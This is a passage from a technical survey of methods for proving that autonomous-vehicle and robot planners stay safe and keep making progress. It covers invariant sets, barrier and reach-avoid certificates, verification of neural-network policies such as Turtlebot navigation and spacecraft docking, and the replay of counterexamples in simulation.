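- v is between v_min and v_max.

The minimum speed is high enough for the vehicle to carry out any steering command that the second condition allows.

Wongpiromsarn and colleagues first prove that a vehicle in Iₖ stays there as long as it remains on the same segment. They show that the vehicle cannot cross the boundary of Iₖ because either the current command turns it back there, or the controller issued that command far enough from the boundary to issue another before the vehicle reaches it. This argument does not require solving the equations of motion.

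They then prove that the sets shrink. If the vehicle is in Iₖ, it is in Iₖ₊₁ one control period later. Iₖ₊₁ lies inside Iₖ and is strictly smaller until the errors fall to a certain threshold. The longer a segment is, the better aligned the vehicle is by the end of it.

At a waypoint, the controller starts measuring the errors relative to the next segment, so they jump. The vehicle remains in the largest set, I₀, only if the errors were small enough before the jump, which constrains the planned path. Every segment must be at least 2v_maxΔ + a₀ long, which is three metres if v_max is 10 m/s, Δ is 0.1 seconds and a₀ is one metre. The segment before a sharp turn must be long enough. If the planner sends a new path, the path must begin at the vehicle's current position and point roughly in the direction of travel, and the vehicle must not be going too fast when the path arrives.

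If the vehicle stays in I₀, its deviation is always within a₀, which is the safety property. Its speed is also at least v_min, and its heading differs from the segment's direction by at most a fixed angle below 90 degrees. If v_min is 2 m/s and that angle is 60 degrees, the vehicle gets closer to the waypoint by at least one metre per second. The minimum speed has the same role as the half-metre minimum in the distance example.

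**Well-behaved braking.** To keep the speed above v_min, the proof must also assume that the brakes come on only above a certain speed and are released before the vehicle becomes too slow. Suppose v_min is 2 m/s, the brakes slow the vehicle by 4 m/s² and Δ is 0.1 seconds. Braking may then start only above 2.4 m/s, and from 6 m/s it may last at most 0.9 seconds. The 0.4 m/s margin covers the speed the vehicle could lose before the controller next reads the brake signal.

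This assumption excludes the low-speed braking that kept Alice in the loop, as well as any vehicle that stops, for instance at a red light or to wait for a gap. The theorem therefore does not show that Alice as built would have got through the intersection, but it does show which combinations of turns and braking are safe. Larger starting sets allow sharper turns, but only if the brakes come on at higher speeds. The team had not worked out this trade-off before the competition and had allowed both sharp turns and low-speed braking. In later simulations, the vehicle made a sharp left turn when the path met the conditions, and the stutter returned when the path did not meet them. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues concluded that the cause was an unfortunate choice of parameters, not an inherent flaw in the design.

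The proof covers a simplified controller and a simplified vehicle. For example, the real steering limit applied to how fast the wheels turned, but the model limits their angle, which the group regards as a cautious simplification. The proof also treats the planner only as a source of suitable paths, without modelling its internals or showing that Alice's planner produced such paths. A planner that kept replacing the path before the vehicle reached the next waypoint could meet every condition and still send the vehicle round in circles.

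### A racing planner that completes its laps

*Safety and Progress Proofs of a Reactive Autonomous Racing Algorithm* (Karimi, Goyal and Duggirala, 2024) includes the planner in the proof. The planner has no map and no memory. At each moment it uses a laser scan to draw a line, known as a Voronoi diagram, midway between the track walls. It then picks the point ahead where this line crosses a circle of radius ℓ around the rear axle, and the controller steers towards that point.

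The planner draws its line from only the walls that the scanner can detect, so the first part of the proof shows when this line agrees with the one for the whole track. Let R be the scanner's range, L its distance from the rear axle, m and M the smallest and largest widths of the track, and D the smallest distance that the scanner ever comes to a wall. Inside the circle, the two lines agree if

- R > M,
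- R > L + ℓ + M/2,
- D² ≥ (L + ℓ)² − m²/4.

The third condition prevents a near wall from hiding a wall that matters. With L = 0.3, ℓ = 1 and m = 2 metres, the scanner must stay at least 0.83 metres from the walls, so where the track is narrowest it can stray only 17 centimetres from the middle. Reducing ℓ to 0.7 metres makes the condition hold automatically, but the designer cannot simply shrink the circle, because a point too close to the car can make it steer too sharply.

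The second part computes forward reachable sets. The researchers model the car as a bicycle with a position and a heading, and use a separate mode for each edge of the midline. The exact condition for switching edges has an awkward shape, so they enlarge it, which makes the model an over-approximation. The tool CORA then follows the set of possible states around the track. On the first track, the set reached a fixed point during the second lap, when it fell inside the set from the first lap. No new states can appear after that, and the set had not touched the walls, which proves safety for all time.

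Proving progress requires the whole set to travel around the track before it returns inside an earlier version of itself. Every later lap then repeats the same pattern. A fixed point alone is not enough, because a parked car reaches one immediately.

Karimi and colleagues obtained such proofs for five tracks, each taking about a minute of computation. CORA failed when the set of starting states was too large, so they wrote a procedure that splits the set into smaller pieces. The procedure looks for one piece with a fixed point, then stops the calculation for each other piece once its reachable set falls inside that of the first. On turns sharper than 90 degrees, CORA could not prove safety even from small starting sets. Two other tools, Flow* and C2E2, overestimated the reachable sets by too much to be useful. The car may still be safe in the cases where these tools failed.

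The proof assumes that the wheels do not slip and that nothing else moves on the track. Without slipping, the shape of the path does not depend on speed as long as the speed is not zero, so the researchers could analyse steering separately. Proving progress also requires a minimum speed, because a car whose speed halved every second would follow the same safe path but might never finish the lap. In tests, the planner completed laps on nine simulated circuits and drove a small model car around two real courses, one of them an office with tables and chairs.

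### What a failed search for a certificate means

Wongpiromsarn and colleagues found their sets by hand and described the progress proof as quite involved. Software can search for a certificate if an engineer first fixes its general form, such as a polynomial of degree four with unknown coefficients. The usual method is to rewrite each condition as a requirement that some polynomial be a sum of squares, which ensures that it is never negative. An optimiser then finds the coefficients. A neural network can replace the polynomial, as in Giacobbe and colleagues' method.

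If the search finds nothing, the property may be false, the degree may be too low, or the conditions may be stricter than the property requires. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 try to rule out the last possibility with conditions that are both necessary and sufficient, so that a certificate exists whenever the property holds.

Most of them deal with random disturbances, such as wind or other drivers' choices, and require the car to reach the target safely with probability at least p. A reach-avoid proof therefore needs a lower limit on the probability of success. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) explains that standard barrier techniques give only an upper limit on the probability of something bad, which is what a safety proof needs.

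Cao and colleagues begin with the direct combination of two functions, h₁ and h₂, neither of which may be negative. Write E[h(x′)] for the average value of h after the next step. The conditions are

- h₁(x) ≤ 1 − p for every starting state,
- h₁(x) ≥ 1 outside the safe set,
- E[h₁(x′)] ≤ h₁(x) inside the safe set,
- E[h₂(x′)] ≤ h₂(x) − η inside the safe set but outside the target.

The first function limits the risk of ever leaving the safe set, and the second is a ranking function that falls on average. Requiring both can be much too strict. If the disturbances can be arbitrarily large, as with a normal distribution, and the safe set is bounded, almost every run eventually leaves it. The conditions then hold only for p = 0, even if most runs reach the target long before they leave.

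A less strict condition uses one function v, which must be at least p at the start, at most 1 in the target and at most 0 outside the safe set. At every safe state outside the target, it must satisfy v(x) ≤ E[v(x′)]. This condition is necessary and sufficient, but only if runs cannot stay in the safe set for ever without reaching the target, which a progress proof itself has to show. For example, if a car is parked safely outside the target and v is 1 throughout the safe set, v meets every requirement with p = 1, although the car never arrives.

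Multiplying by a constant γ below 1 removes that assumption. The condition becomes

v(x) ≤ γE[v(x′)].

For a parked car this gives v ≤ γv, so v cannot be positive. For the car that covers half a metre per step, we can take γ = 0.9 and v = 0.9ⁿ, where n is the largest number of steps the car may still need. With ten metres left, v is about 0.12. Since v must grow by a factor of at least 1/0.9 at each step but cannot exceed 1, the car must arrive within 20 steps.

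*Converse Barrier Certificates for Set-Based Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (2026) proves that such a function must exist, with one value of γ for a whole closed and bounded set of starting states. *Sufficient and Necessary Continuous Barrier-like Conditions for Discrete-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (2026) shows that a continuous function is enough if the condition includes one more constant. This matters for computation because polynomials are continuous. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) lets the function also depend on time, which is useful for deadlines.

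*Necessary and Sufficient Lyapunov-Like Conditions for Reach-Avoid Verification* (Xue, 2026) extends the result to deterministic systems whose control inputs have not been fixed. The proof uses a hypothetical driver who picks every command at random. If some sequence of commands reaches the target safely, slightly different sequences do too, so the random driver has a positive probability of success. Conversely, if the random driver can succeed, a successful sequence exists. The certificate therefore proves that the task is possible from every starting state, which this report calls reachability. It does not prove that a particular planner completes the task.

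*Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-like Conditions for Continuous-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (Xue, 2026) proves that a polynomial certificate exists whenever the probability of success is strictly above the required level. If the equations of motion are also polynomial, a sum-of-squares search will find a certificate at some degree, although that degree may be too high to compute. The theorem requires random disturbances to act on every state variable in every direction. Ordinary car models do not meet this requirement, because wind and steering errors act directly on speed and heading and affect position only through them.

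### Certificates for repeated progress

Reach-avoid certificates cover a single arrival. Requirements such as G F D belong to the ω-regular properties, the larger class that Büchi automata can describe.

A ranking function on the combined system and automaton, like the one that Giacobbe and colleagues train, can prove such a property, but it is often hard to find one quantity that works everywhere. Using two quantities carelessly is unsound. Suppose every step lowers either the number of junctions ahead or the number of cars in the queue, but may raise the other. The pair can then loop from (3, 1) to (2, 2) and back. Closure certificates avoid this by assigning a number to each pair of an earlier and a later state, instead of to a single state. The number must be zero or more whenever the later state is reachable from the earlier one. The proof can then compare states any number of steps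 apart, and comparing the two visits to (3, 1) would show that neither count had fallen. *Control Closure Certificates* (2025) uses the same idea to design controllers.

Oumer and colleagues replace the single function with several, which they call a vector certificate. Each function can be simpler, and in a vector closure certificate different functions can handle different regions. In a safety test on a two-variable oscillator, finding a single closure certificate took 1,263 seconds and required degree five. Finding three functions of degree four took 119 seconds, although finding an ordinary barrier certificate took only 69. In a three-variable system that had to leave certain regions for good, the search found no single closure certificate up to degree four, the highest the computer could handle. It found two closure functions of degree three in 391 seconds, and two ranking functions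 of the same degree in 50 seconds.

The engineer has to choose in advance how the functions depend on one another, which for now means trying different combinations. The largest test system had four variables, and none of the test systems was a vehicle. The racing car's model has three variables, and adding the car's speed and one oncoming car's position and speed would make six.

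## Checking a planner that is a neural network

The planners in the proofs so far followed rules an engineer wrote: a table of modes for the car behind the van, a steering law for Alice, and a geometric construction for the racing car. When a neural network makes the decisions, training sets the numbers inside it, and nobody can tell by reading them what the car will do. The network is still a fixed formula, so a computer can prove things about it, but the computation needed grows very quickly with the network's size.

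### What a verifier computes

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. In the networks that are easiest to verify, each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds them up, and replaces a negative result with zero. This last step is called ReLU, where ReLU(x) = max(0, x).

A neural-network verifier takes a trained network N, a condition P on the input and a condition Q on the output. It searches for an input x such that P(x) and Q(N(x)) both hold. Engineers normally write Q to describe a failure. A result of SAT ("satisfiable") comes with an input that causes the failure, while UNSAT means that no input permitted by P causes it.

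Suppose that a network with two neurons decides when to pass the parked van. Its input t is the number of seconds until the next oncoming car, and the automated car pulls out if the output is zero or more:

N(t) = ReLU(t − 3) − 2 ReLU(t − 8) − 2.

Passing takes five seconds. To check safety, we let P be 0 ≤ t < 5 and Q be N(t) ≥ 0. The verifier returns UNSAT, so the car never pulls out when it has less than five seconds to pass. To check that the car does pull out when it has enough time, we let P be 5 ≤ t ≤ 15 and Q be N(t) < 0. The verifier can split this query into cases according to which neurons output zero. For t between 5 and 8, N(t) equals t − 5, which is never negative. For t above 8, N(t) equals 11 − t, which is negative when t is above 11, so the verifier returns SAT with an input such as t = 12.

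The car therefore stays behind the van even though the road is clear for twelve seconds. If its sensors report 15 whenever no other car is in sight, the car will wait forever on an empty street. A network might learn a fault like this if its training data included few empty streets.

With n neurons there can be 2ⁿ cases. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) note in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, the report of an annual verification competition, that the problem is NP-complete. Every known exact method can therefore take exponential time in the worst case. Verifiers try to avoid checking most of the cases by first estimating the range of each neuron's output. For t between 5 and 11, the first neuron's output is between 2 and 8, and the second's is between 0 and 3. Combining these ranges puts N(t) between −6 and 6, which doesn't rule out a negative output. The true range is 0 to 3, but the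 estimate is wider because it ignores that both neurons depend on the same t. Such an over-approximation can prove that a property holds but cannot show that one fails.

### Chaining copies of the network

A query with one copy of the network covers one decision, but most loops involve several. In a technique called unrolling, an engineer checks k decisions by putting k copies of the network into one query and adding equations for how each decision changes the next input.

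Suppose the planner checks the road every six seconds and oncoming cars pass every seven. If the next oncoming car is t seconds away at one check, and t is below 6, the next one is t + 1 seconds away at the following check. A query with two copies of the network, both with negative outputs, meaning the car waits, has the solution t = 3 and then t = 4. This shows only that the car can wait at two successive checks. A loop also has to return to its first state, which takes seven checks on this street. With seven copies and that extra condition, the result is UNSAT, because at least one of the seven inputs is between 5 and 6, and the car pulls out at that input. If oncoming cars pass every six seconds instead, the input is the same at every check, and a single copy is enough to find the loop at t = 3.

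Each copy of the network adds its neurons to the query. A network with 32 neurons has up to about four billion cases, and twelve copies can have more than 10¹¹⁵. Verifiers have to rule out almost all of these without examining them one by one.

### 780 policies for a small robot

In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (2022), Amir, Corsi and colleagues used queries of this kind to look for loops in policies for a Turtlebot 3, a small wheeled research robot. The robot has no map. Its network receives nine numbers: seven laser distance readings at 30-degree intervals, and the angle and distance to the target. The network has two hidden layers of 16 neurons each and three outputs, one for each action. The robot takes the action with the highest output, which moves it forward five centimetres or turns it 30 degrees left or right on the spot.

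The group trained policies with three reinforcement learning algorithms, DDQN, Reinforce and PPO. The robot earned reward for getting closer to the target, with a bonus of 1 for arriving, a penalty of 1 for a collision and a penalty of 0.001 for each step. The group discounted later rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, so a robot that turns on the spot forever accumulates only 0.1 in step penalties, although it also loses the bonus for arriving. For each algorithm, they used 52 random seeds and kept five policies per seed, trained for different lengths of time. All 780 policies had succeeded in at least 96% of their training attempts, so their success rates differed little.

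The group ran six queries on each policy with the verifier Marabou. Three looked for situations in which the robot drives forward into an obstacle ahead, slightly to the left or slightly to the right, even though it has room to turn. One looked for a two-step loop of right and left turns, and two looked for endless full turns, made of twelve 30-degree steps in one direction. The table gives the results for the 260 policies from each algorithm. The last column combines both directions and leaves out queries that did not finish.

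| Algorithm | Policies with any collision | Policies with a left-right loop | Full-turn queries that found a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDQN | 260 | 260 | 44.8% |
| Reinforce | 256 | 145 | 30.7% |
| PPO | 236 | 214 | 12.4% |

Of the 780 policies, 778 violated at least one of the six properties. The only two that passed came from PPO.

The collision queries usually took seconds, the two-step queries minutes and the twelve-step queries hours. Marabou reached its twelve-hour limit on 9.6% of all queries. These were all twelve-step queries, so about 29% of the twelve-step queries have no result, including more than half of those for DDQN.

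### How the loop queries work

The difficult part of a query with several steps is connecting the readings from one step to the next. Without that connection, a wall could be there at the first step and gone at the second. Amir and colleagues avoided this by making the angle between neighbouring laser beams equal to the robot's turning angle. When the robot turns right, each beam points where its neighbour pointed before. The readings l₁, ..., l₇ become l₂, ..., l₈, and only l₈ is new, which they call a sliding window.

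It also makes the queries much smaller. Twelve copies of the network have 108 inputs, but a robot turning on the spot measures distances in only twelve directions. Those twelve distances, the first angle to the target and the distance to the target determine all 108 inputs.

The policy has no memory, and the query assumes that nothing around the robot moves. So if the robot returns to an earlier heading without having moved forward, it gets the same readings and, by the repeated-state argument, repeats its turns forever. In one of the group's examples, a robot alternates between right and left turns in front of a reachable target. Adding an obstacle 30 degrees to its left changes the readings enough for it to escape the loop and reach the target.

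The three loop queries together cover every way the robot can turn on the spot forever. Suppose the robot turns right. At the new heading, it either turns left, which returns it to the first heading and completes the two-step loop, or turns right again. If it never turns left, it completes a full circle. The same argument applies if it starts by turning left.

The queries don't cover loops in which the robot moves forward. Amir and colleagues call progress towards the target the natural liveness property, but they could not formulate it without a map. When the robot moves forward, its readings change in a way that depends on the shape of everything around it, so the sliding window no longer applies. They therefore settled for the weaker property that the robot never gets stuck turning on the spot, which a robot that endlessly circles a pillar still satisfies.

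A policy can also fail to arrive because it is too cautious. The group measured this by finding how far away an obstacle straight ahead must be before the robot will drive forward. The distance was 0.42 metres for one of the two policies that passed and 0.88 metres for the other. The second policy may fail to reach a target close to an obstacle, even though it passed all six checks.

### What SAT and UNSAT mean here

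A SAT result means that at least one input produces the failure. It doesn't show how common such inputs are, so a policy can succeed in 96% of training attempts and still have a loop. The query can also start from any permitted set of readings, including ones the robot might not encounter on a typical journey. Amir and colleagues reproduced collisions and loops from their results on a physical Turtlebot, which shows that the failures are not just products of the model, but the paper doesn't report how often they occur.

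Reinforce and PPO train policies that choose each action with some probability, and the group converted these policies into ones that always take the most likely action. Without this conversion, a robot would eventually leave a loop by chance. If it made the expected turn with probability 0.99 at each step, it would have about a 37% chance of still being in the loop after 100 steps.

An UNSAT result rules out only clear violations. In a collision query, the group required the output for "forward" to exceed the others by a margin larger than 75% of the margins they had measured in ordinary runs. For loop queries, they divided this margin by the number of steps. They wanted to compare algorithms whose outputs have different scales fairly, and a loop with a clear margin is also more likely to persist despite small sensor errors. But the robot takes the action with the highest output, however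 small the difference, so the numbers of violations are lower limits, and the two policies that passed may still have loops with smaller margins.

More training did not reliably remove loops. The group found 21 cases for DDQN, ten for Reinforce and one for PPO in which a policy had no full-turn loop but a longer-trained policy from the same seed did. A proof for one version of a planner therefore doesn't carry over to the next, even if only the length of training has changed.

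### Comparison with gradient search

Gradient search looks for failures with less computation. It starts from one input and changes it step by step in the direction that brings the output closest to a failure. In the van example with t between 5 and 15, a search that starts at 10 moves upwards and soon passes 11, where the car wrongly waits. A search that starts at 7 moves downwards, because the output falls in that direction, and gets stuck at 5 without finding a failure.

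Amir and colleagues ran a standard gradient method on the three collision properties, starting from the centre of the permitted inputs and taking 40 steps. It found 1,421 violations, about two thirds of the 2,126 that the verifier found. The share was 88% for Reinforce but only 53% for DDQN, so the gradient results would have made DDQN look much safer than it was. Starting from several points would probably have found more violations, but no number of starting points would have proved that none exist. The group also considered the method unsuitable for loops over several steps.

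### k-induction

Unrolling k steps from the starting states covers only the first k steps of a run. k-induction also uses k copies of the network, but the first copy may start from any state, or any state in a chosen region. The result then applies throughout a run, because each moment is the start of another k steps.

To prove an invariant by k-induction, an engineer shows that it holds in the first k states of every run, and that whenever it holds in k successive states, it also holds in the next one. To prove progress, the engineer chooses a ranking function V and shows that V is always lower by at least a fixed amount ε after k steps, though it may rise in between.

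Suppose a car in a tight car park repeatedly reverses one metre in one step, then drives forward one metre in each of the next two. Its distance to the exit changes by +1, −1, −1, +1 and so on. The ordinary ranking condition fails when the car reverses, and k = 2 fails because the first two changes cancel out. Any three successive changes add up to −1, so k = 3 works.

In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024) tried this on a simulated spacecraft that has to dock with another. The state consists of two position coordinates and two velocities, and a network chooses the thrust. Verifying the original network, which had two layers of 256 neurons, was slow and often failed for every k they tried. In one counterexample, the spacecraft moved steadily away from its target for many steps before turning round.

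The group then changed the network to suit the verifier. They reduced each layer to 20 neurons, switched to ReLU and changed the reward to favour a direct approach. They also trained it from starting points within 5 metres of the target instead of 150. The spacecraft could still move away at first, so they proved a weaker condition, that either the distance to the target or the speed had to fall by at least ε after k steps. They measured both as sums of absolute values along the two axes. They divided the states into 71 regions and proved the condition in all of them, with k between 1 and 12. The slowest region took 72 minutes, and half took less than two seconds.

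If the distance never fell, the condition would require the speed to keep falling by ε until it was negative, which is impossible. The spacecraft must therefore move closer to its target at some point, but it need not arrive. It could alternate between three metres away at 0.1 m/s and two metres away at 0.2 m/s, because each change lowers either the distance or the speed. Mandal and colleagues say that a proof of arrival needs a second condition, that a spacecraft which has started to approach keeps getting closer, and they leave this to future work. The proof also covers only positions within 25 metres and speeds within 0.2 m/s along each axis, so it needs a separate argument that the spacecraft stays within those limits.

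They also tried dividing the states into a grid and checking which cells the spacecraft could move between. The grid contained cycles, and longer ones kept appearing as the cells got smaller. Merging states causes the same problem for hand-written planners.

### Training a certificate along with the controller

An engineer can check a reach-avoid certificate one step at a time instead of chaining together many copies of a neural controller. Mandal, Amir and colleagues applied this idea to the same docking problem in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024). In their simulations, even the controllers that docked reliably took at least 50 steps on average, which the researchers considered too many to unroll into such a chain.

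Their certificate V is a second neural network, with two layers of 30 neurons. They trained it together with a controller that had two layers of 20. The verifier then looked for any state from which one step violates the conditions on V. If it found one, they added that state and others near it to the training data and retrained both networks. They repeated this until the verifier found no violations.

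The basic method succeeded only once, for spacecraft that started within one metre of the target along each axis. Two changes extended it.

The group first used a simple rule to fix the value of V inside the target and the unsafe region, so the network had to learn V only for the states in between. This worked within the twelve-hour limit for starts up to three metres away.

They then trained several controllers in sequence. The first brings the spacecraft to the target from nearby, the second from further out to a region where the first can take over, and so on. Five controllers, each with its own certificate, covered starting positions up to eleven metres from the target along each axis. Training and verifying them took just over nine hours.

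This proves arrival, which the k-induction result did not. It gives almost no information about how long arrival takes, because V has to fall by only 10⁻⁷ at each step. A fall of one unit could take ten million steps, although controllers of a similar size docked in 50 to 60 steps on average in simulation. A guaranteed deadline would need a separate proof or a larger required fall at each step.

The group's simulations also showed that a controller can learn to arrive reliably without learning to stay safe. Before any training with certificates, a controller with two layers of 32 neurons docked in all 4,000 runs but kept to the speed limit in only 5% of them.

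### Planners with memory

The Turtlebot's policy uses only the current readings, but a driving planner usually also needs some memory. A recurrent network stores this memory in its hidden state, a set of numbers it updates at every step. The repeated-state argument then applies only if the hidden state repeats too.

*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) checks neural-network agents with memory against temporal-logic formulas, including formulas with no time limit. The paper proves that no algorithm can decide every case without a time limit, so its tool combines three partial methods: unrolling, a search for lassos and a search for invariants. The tool returns "unknown" if all three fail.

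The lasso search can report a lasso that doesn't exist when there are many starting states. As printed, the algorithm computes the set of states reachable after each number of steps without meeting the goal. It reports a lasso if two of these sets overlap. Suppose a car starts between 10 and 12 metres from a waypoint and drives exactly one metre per step. After one step it is between 9 and 11 metres away, so the two sets overlap, even though the car reaches the waypoint from every starting position. A correct search has to require that a single run visit the same state twice.

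The networks had one or two recurrent layers with at most 32 neurons each. For a simulated lunar lander, the tool took about seven to nine minutes to check a limit on the lander's angle after ten steps. An earlier method took 23 to 37 minutes, and an older one could not check more than five steps within its time limit of almost three hours.

Hosseini and colleagues also checked a requirement of the form G F D, that an agent "always eventually" reach a landmark. They checked it over at most nine steps, which turns it into a deadline. The time needed for the check grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

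### Networks and horizons in recent competitions

*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) compares five tools on twelve problems in which a neural network controls a moving system. The tools compute forward reachable sets for the network and the system together. All the problems have a fixed time limit, so none tests whether a system keeps making progress forever.

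The example closest to everyday driving is adaptive cruise control. A network with five layers of 20 neurons controls a car's acceleration. Each tool had to prove that the car keeps a safe distance for five seconds when the car in front brakes. All five tools succeeded, taking from less than 0.1 seconds to 27 seconds. The fastest simplified the problem by letting the network act continuously instead of ten times a second. The requirement does not include progress, so a car that stopped would also satisfy it.

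In another problem, a simple model of a car must reach a small target region about ten metres away within ten seconds, with nothing else on the road. A network of 500 neurons sets the car's steering and acceleration. Three tools proved this in 8 to 16 seconds for starting positions in a five-centimetre square and headings within a range of about half a degree. Covering a ten-metre square and all headings with sets of that size would take about 25 million proofs. At eight seconds each, that is more than six years of computing for one narrow range of speeds, although larger sets might work in some places.

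The largest network in the competition controls a version of the docking spacecraft. It has two layers of 256 neurons, with about 68,000 parameters in total, and must keep the spacecraft within a speed limit for 40 seconds. No tool proved this for the full range of starting speeds, but JuliaReach proved it for half that range. The problem with the most control steps, about 500 in ten seconds, was balancing a pole on a cart. Only one tool, CORA, reported a proof, and it covered a smaller set of starting states than the problem specified.

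A network's training can matter as much as its size. In one navigation problem, a robot has to avoid an obstacle and be at its goal after six seconds. The organisers supplied two networks of the same size, one with standard training and one trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA took 423 seconds on the first and two seconds on the second. All five tools verified the second network, but only two verified the first.

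The 2026 competition tested four tools on the same twelve problems. Sasaki and colleagues write that these methods still do not work on the very large networks in many real applications.

Tools for verifying single decisions are also improving. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, 2025) splits a query into smaller ones and reports verifying nearly seven times as many problems as leading verifiers, in a test with seven networks and 140 properties. This helps with one pass through a network, but a proof about progress also has to cover the steps between passes.

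Even a correct query can give a result that depends on the computer. The organisers of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural-network verifiers, found in 2025 that some counterexamples caused a violation on one machine but not on another because of small numerical differences. An engineer who finds a loop should therefore check whether it also occurs on the vehicle's hardware.

### Millions of parameters and camera images

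The Turtlebot policies have 483 parameters each. The largest network for which a competition tool proved the full problem in 2025 is a quadrotor controller with about 9,300. A planner with ten million parameters is about a thousand times larger. Difficulty doesn't depend only on the number of parameters, since a verifier can settle many neurons quickly if the range of inputs is small. But a progress proof needs a wide range of inputs and many steps, and both widen the ranges the verifier must consider.

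With camera input, the condition P, which describes the permitted inputs, is hard to write, and faster computers would not solve this. For the Turtlebot, a few limits on distances and angles were enough. A colour image with a million pixels has three million numbers, and no short formula separates pictures of streets from random noise. If P permits every image, the verifier may raise a false alarm by returning an image that no camera will ever record. If P permits only small changes to recorded images, the result doesn't apply to other streets. A query with several steps also needs a formula for the image the camera records after the car moves, including whatever has just come into view.

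A verifier can avoid this problem by leaving the images out of the proof and working with a list of detected objects, which is the kind of input Autoware's planning component takes. The proof then depends on an assumption about detection errors, similar to the earlier assumption that the planner misses at most one step of each gap. Engineers can also use a small network for a single decision, such as when to pull out past a van, and leave the rest to ordinary code that they can check by other means.

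## Using a counterexample: replay, diagnosis and repair

"The planner always makes progress" is a claim about every run, so a single run in which it never does refutes the claim, however many other runs succeed. Some requirements instead limit the probability of failure. Klauck (2025), in a presentation for Bosch, lists the requirement that a cleaning robot's maximum probability of getting stuck stay below a threshold. One stuck run is compatible with that requirement, so to refute it, an engineer needs a set of stuck runs whose combined probability reaches the threshold.

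### What a counterexample has to contain

For a safety property, a counterexample is a finite trace. It begins in a permitted state, takes only steps that the model allows, and ends when the violation is complete. For a liveness property, the usual counterexample is a lasso. If the requirement is G F g → G F D, we have to check four things:

- the path begins in a permitted state and the model allows every step;
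- the complete state at the end of the cycle equals the one at its start, including the planner's memory and the traffic;
- D does not occur in the cycle;
- a gap does occur in it.

The van's lasso W1, N0, W1 passes all four checks. A long simulation in which the car does not arrive usually fails the second check, because nobody has shown that the run returns to an earlier state.

Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta, in *System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems with the VIVAS framework*, tested four learned driving agents in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Each agent had to drive 200 metres along a straight motorway without hitting a car in front. The agents' top speed was about 5 m/s, so the trip took around 40 seconds, and the simulator stopped each run after 100 seconds. One agent, TCP, missed the goal in 1,020 of 1,728 runs. It braked to a standstill whenever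 another vehicle approached in a neighbouring lane. Those runs violate a 100-second deadline, but they do not show that TCP would never have arrived.

Some runs timed out because a stationary car blocked the lane and the agents do not overtake. If that car never moves again, the agent waits forever. Even then, the run does not refute a requirement that assumes the road ahead keeps clearing, because the run violates that assumption.

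To turn a long wait into a counterexample, an engineer can save the complete state of the simulator and the planner at intervals and look for a repeat. Positions with many decimal places rarely repeat exactly, so the engineer can instead prove that the car cannot leave some set of states without D while the traffic repeats its pattern. For example, the proof could show that a car shuffling back and forth stays within the same half-metre, even if it never returns to exactly the same position.

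### Replaying the trace

A counterexample from a model checker is a run of the model, so the engineer next tries it on the real planning software in a full simulator. The engineer reproduces the starting positions and the other cars' movements, and lets the planner make its own decisions.

Goyal and colleagues did this with 144 traffic sequences from a model checker. The model ruled out collisions, so none of the sequences was a violation. Each one specified how two other cars should move around the automated car, and the researchers used a simulator to see whether the agent coped. They sorted the runs by whether the traffic followed the planned sequence and whether the agent met the requirement. For a counterexample, the four outcomes mean the following.

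| | Planner violates the requirement | Planner satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| Run follows the trace | Failure confirmed in simulation | Probably a false alarm |
| Run departs from the trace | Failure in a different situation | Nothing shown either way |

The case in the bottom row is common in practice. Goyal and colleagues ran each sequence twelve times per agent, with four kinds of weather and three starting positions. Interfuser followed the planned sequence more often than any other agent, but only in 816 of its 1,728 runs. It hit a car in front in 81 of those runs and in 172 of the runs that departed from the sequence. Those 172 crashes are still failures of the simulated agent, but they need a separate diagnosis.

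Most of the mismatches came from the model, which assumed a constant cruising speed and limited braking to 4.6 m/s². In simulation, the agents' speed varied by up to 1 m/s either way, and some cars braked at 15 m/s². Small variations in the replay helped, since 90 of the 144 sequences occurred at least once in their twelve runs with Interfuser. One failed replay is therefore a poor reason to dismiss a counterexample.

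Variations also help with diagnosis. In one sequence, Interfuser crashed at night in the rain but not in the other three weather settings. Weather in CARLA affects only the camera images, not the cars' grip or the other sensors, so the crash points to a fault in perception rather than in the planner's rules.

A simulator is itself a model, so a failure there may not occur on a road. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) checked this on a test track with a real car running Apollo, Baidu's driving software. Five of eight track runs based on simulated failures also violated the safety requirement. In one, the car braked, then kept inching forward while the test pedestrian hesitated, and hit the pedestrian. Simulation also understated the risk in a test where it had predicted a safe minimum distance of 5.85 metres. On the track, the car came within 1.94 metres of the pedestrian.

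### Refining the model after a false alarm

If a counterexample is false because the model merges states that differ in reality, the false run shows which states to separate. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues automated this in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000). Their program checks a coarse model and tests whether any counterexample it finds corresponds to a real run. If the counterexample does not, the program splits a merged state and checks again.

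A traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red illustrates the problem. The model merges green and yellow into one state, "go". Because green leads to yellow, "go" has a transition to itself, so the model contains a lasso that starts at red and then stays in "go" forever. This appears to refute the property that the light always turns red again. But when the program follows the lasso in the real system, the first "go" has to be green and the second yellow, and the third matches no real state because yellow leads only to red. Splitting "go" into green and yellow removes the false loop.

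If a merged state on a lasso's cycle stands for n real states, the program can find out whether the lasso is real by trying to follow the cycle n times. A real run that completes n rounds visits that merged state n + 1 times, so it must repeat a real state, which gives a real lasso. For the traffic light, n is 2, and the attempt fails in the second round, so the lasso is not real.

Finding the split that keeps the model smallest is NP-hard, so Clarke and colleagues use a faster method that gives a reasonable split. They tried their program on a Fujitsu circuit design with about 500 one-bit memory elements, which two existing model checkers had failed to verify. The program found a subtle error after three refinements.

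Refinement must end in a finite system because there are only so many states to split. A car's position can take infinitely many values, so refinement would never end for the rolling car that may creep at any speed.

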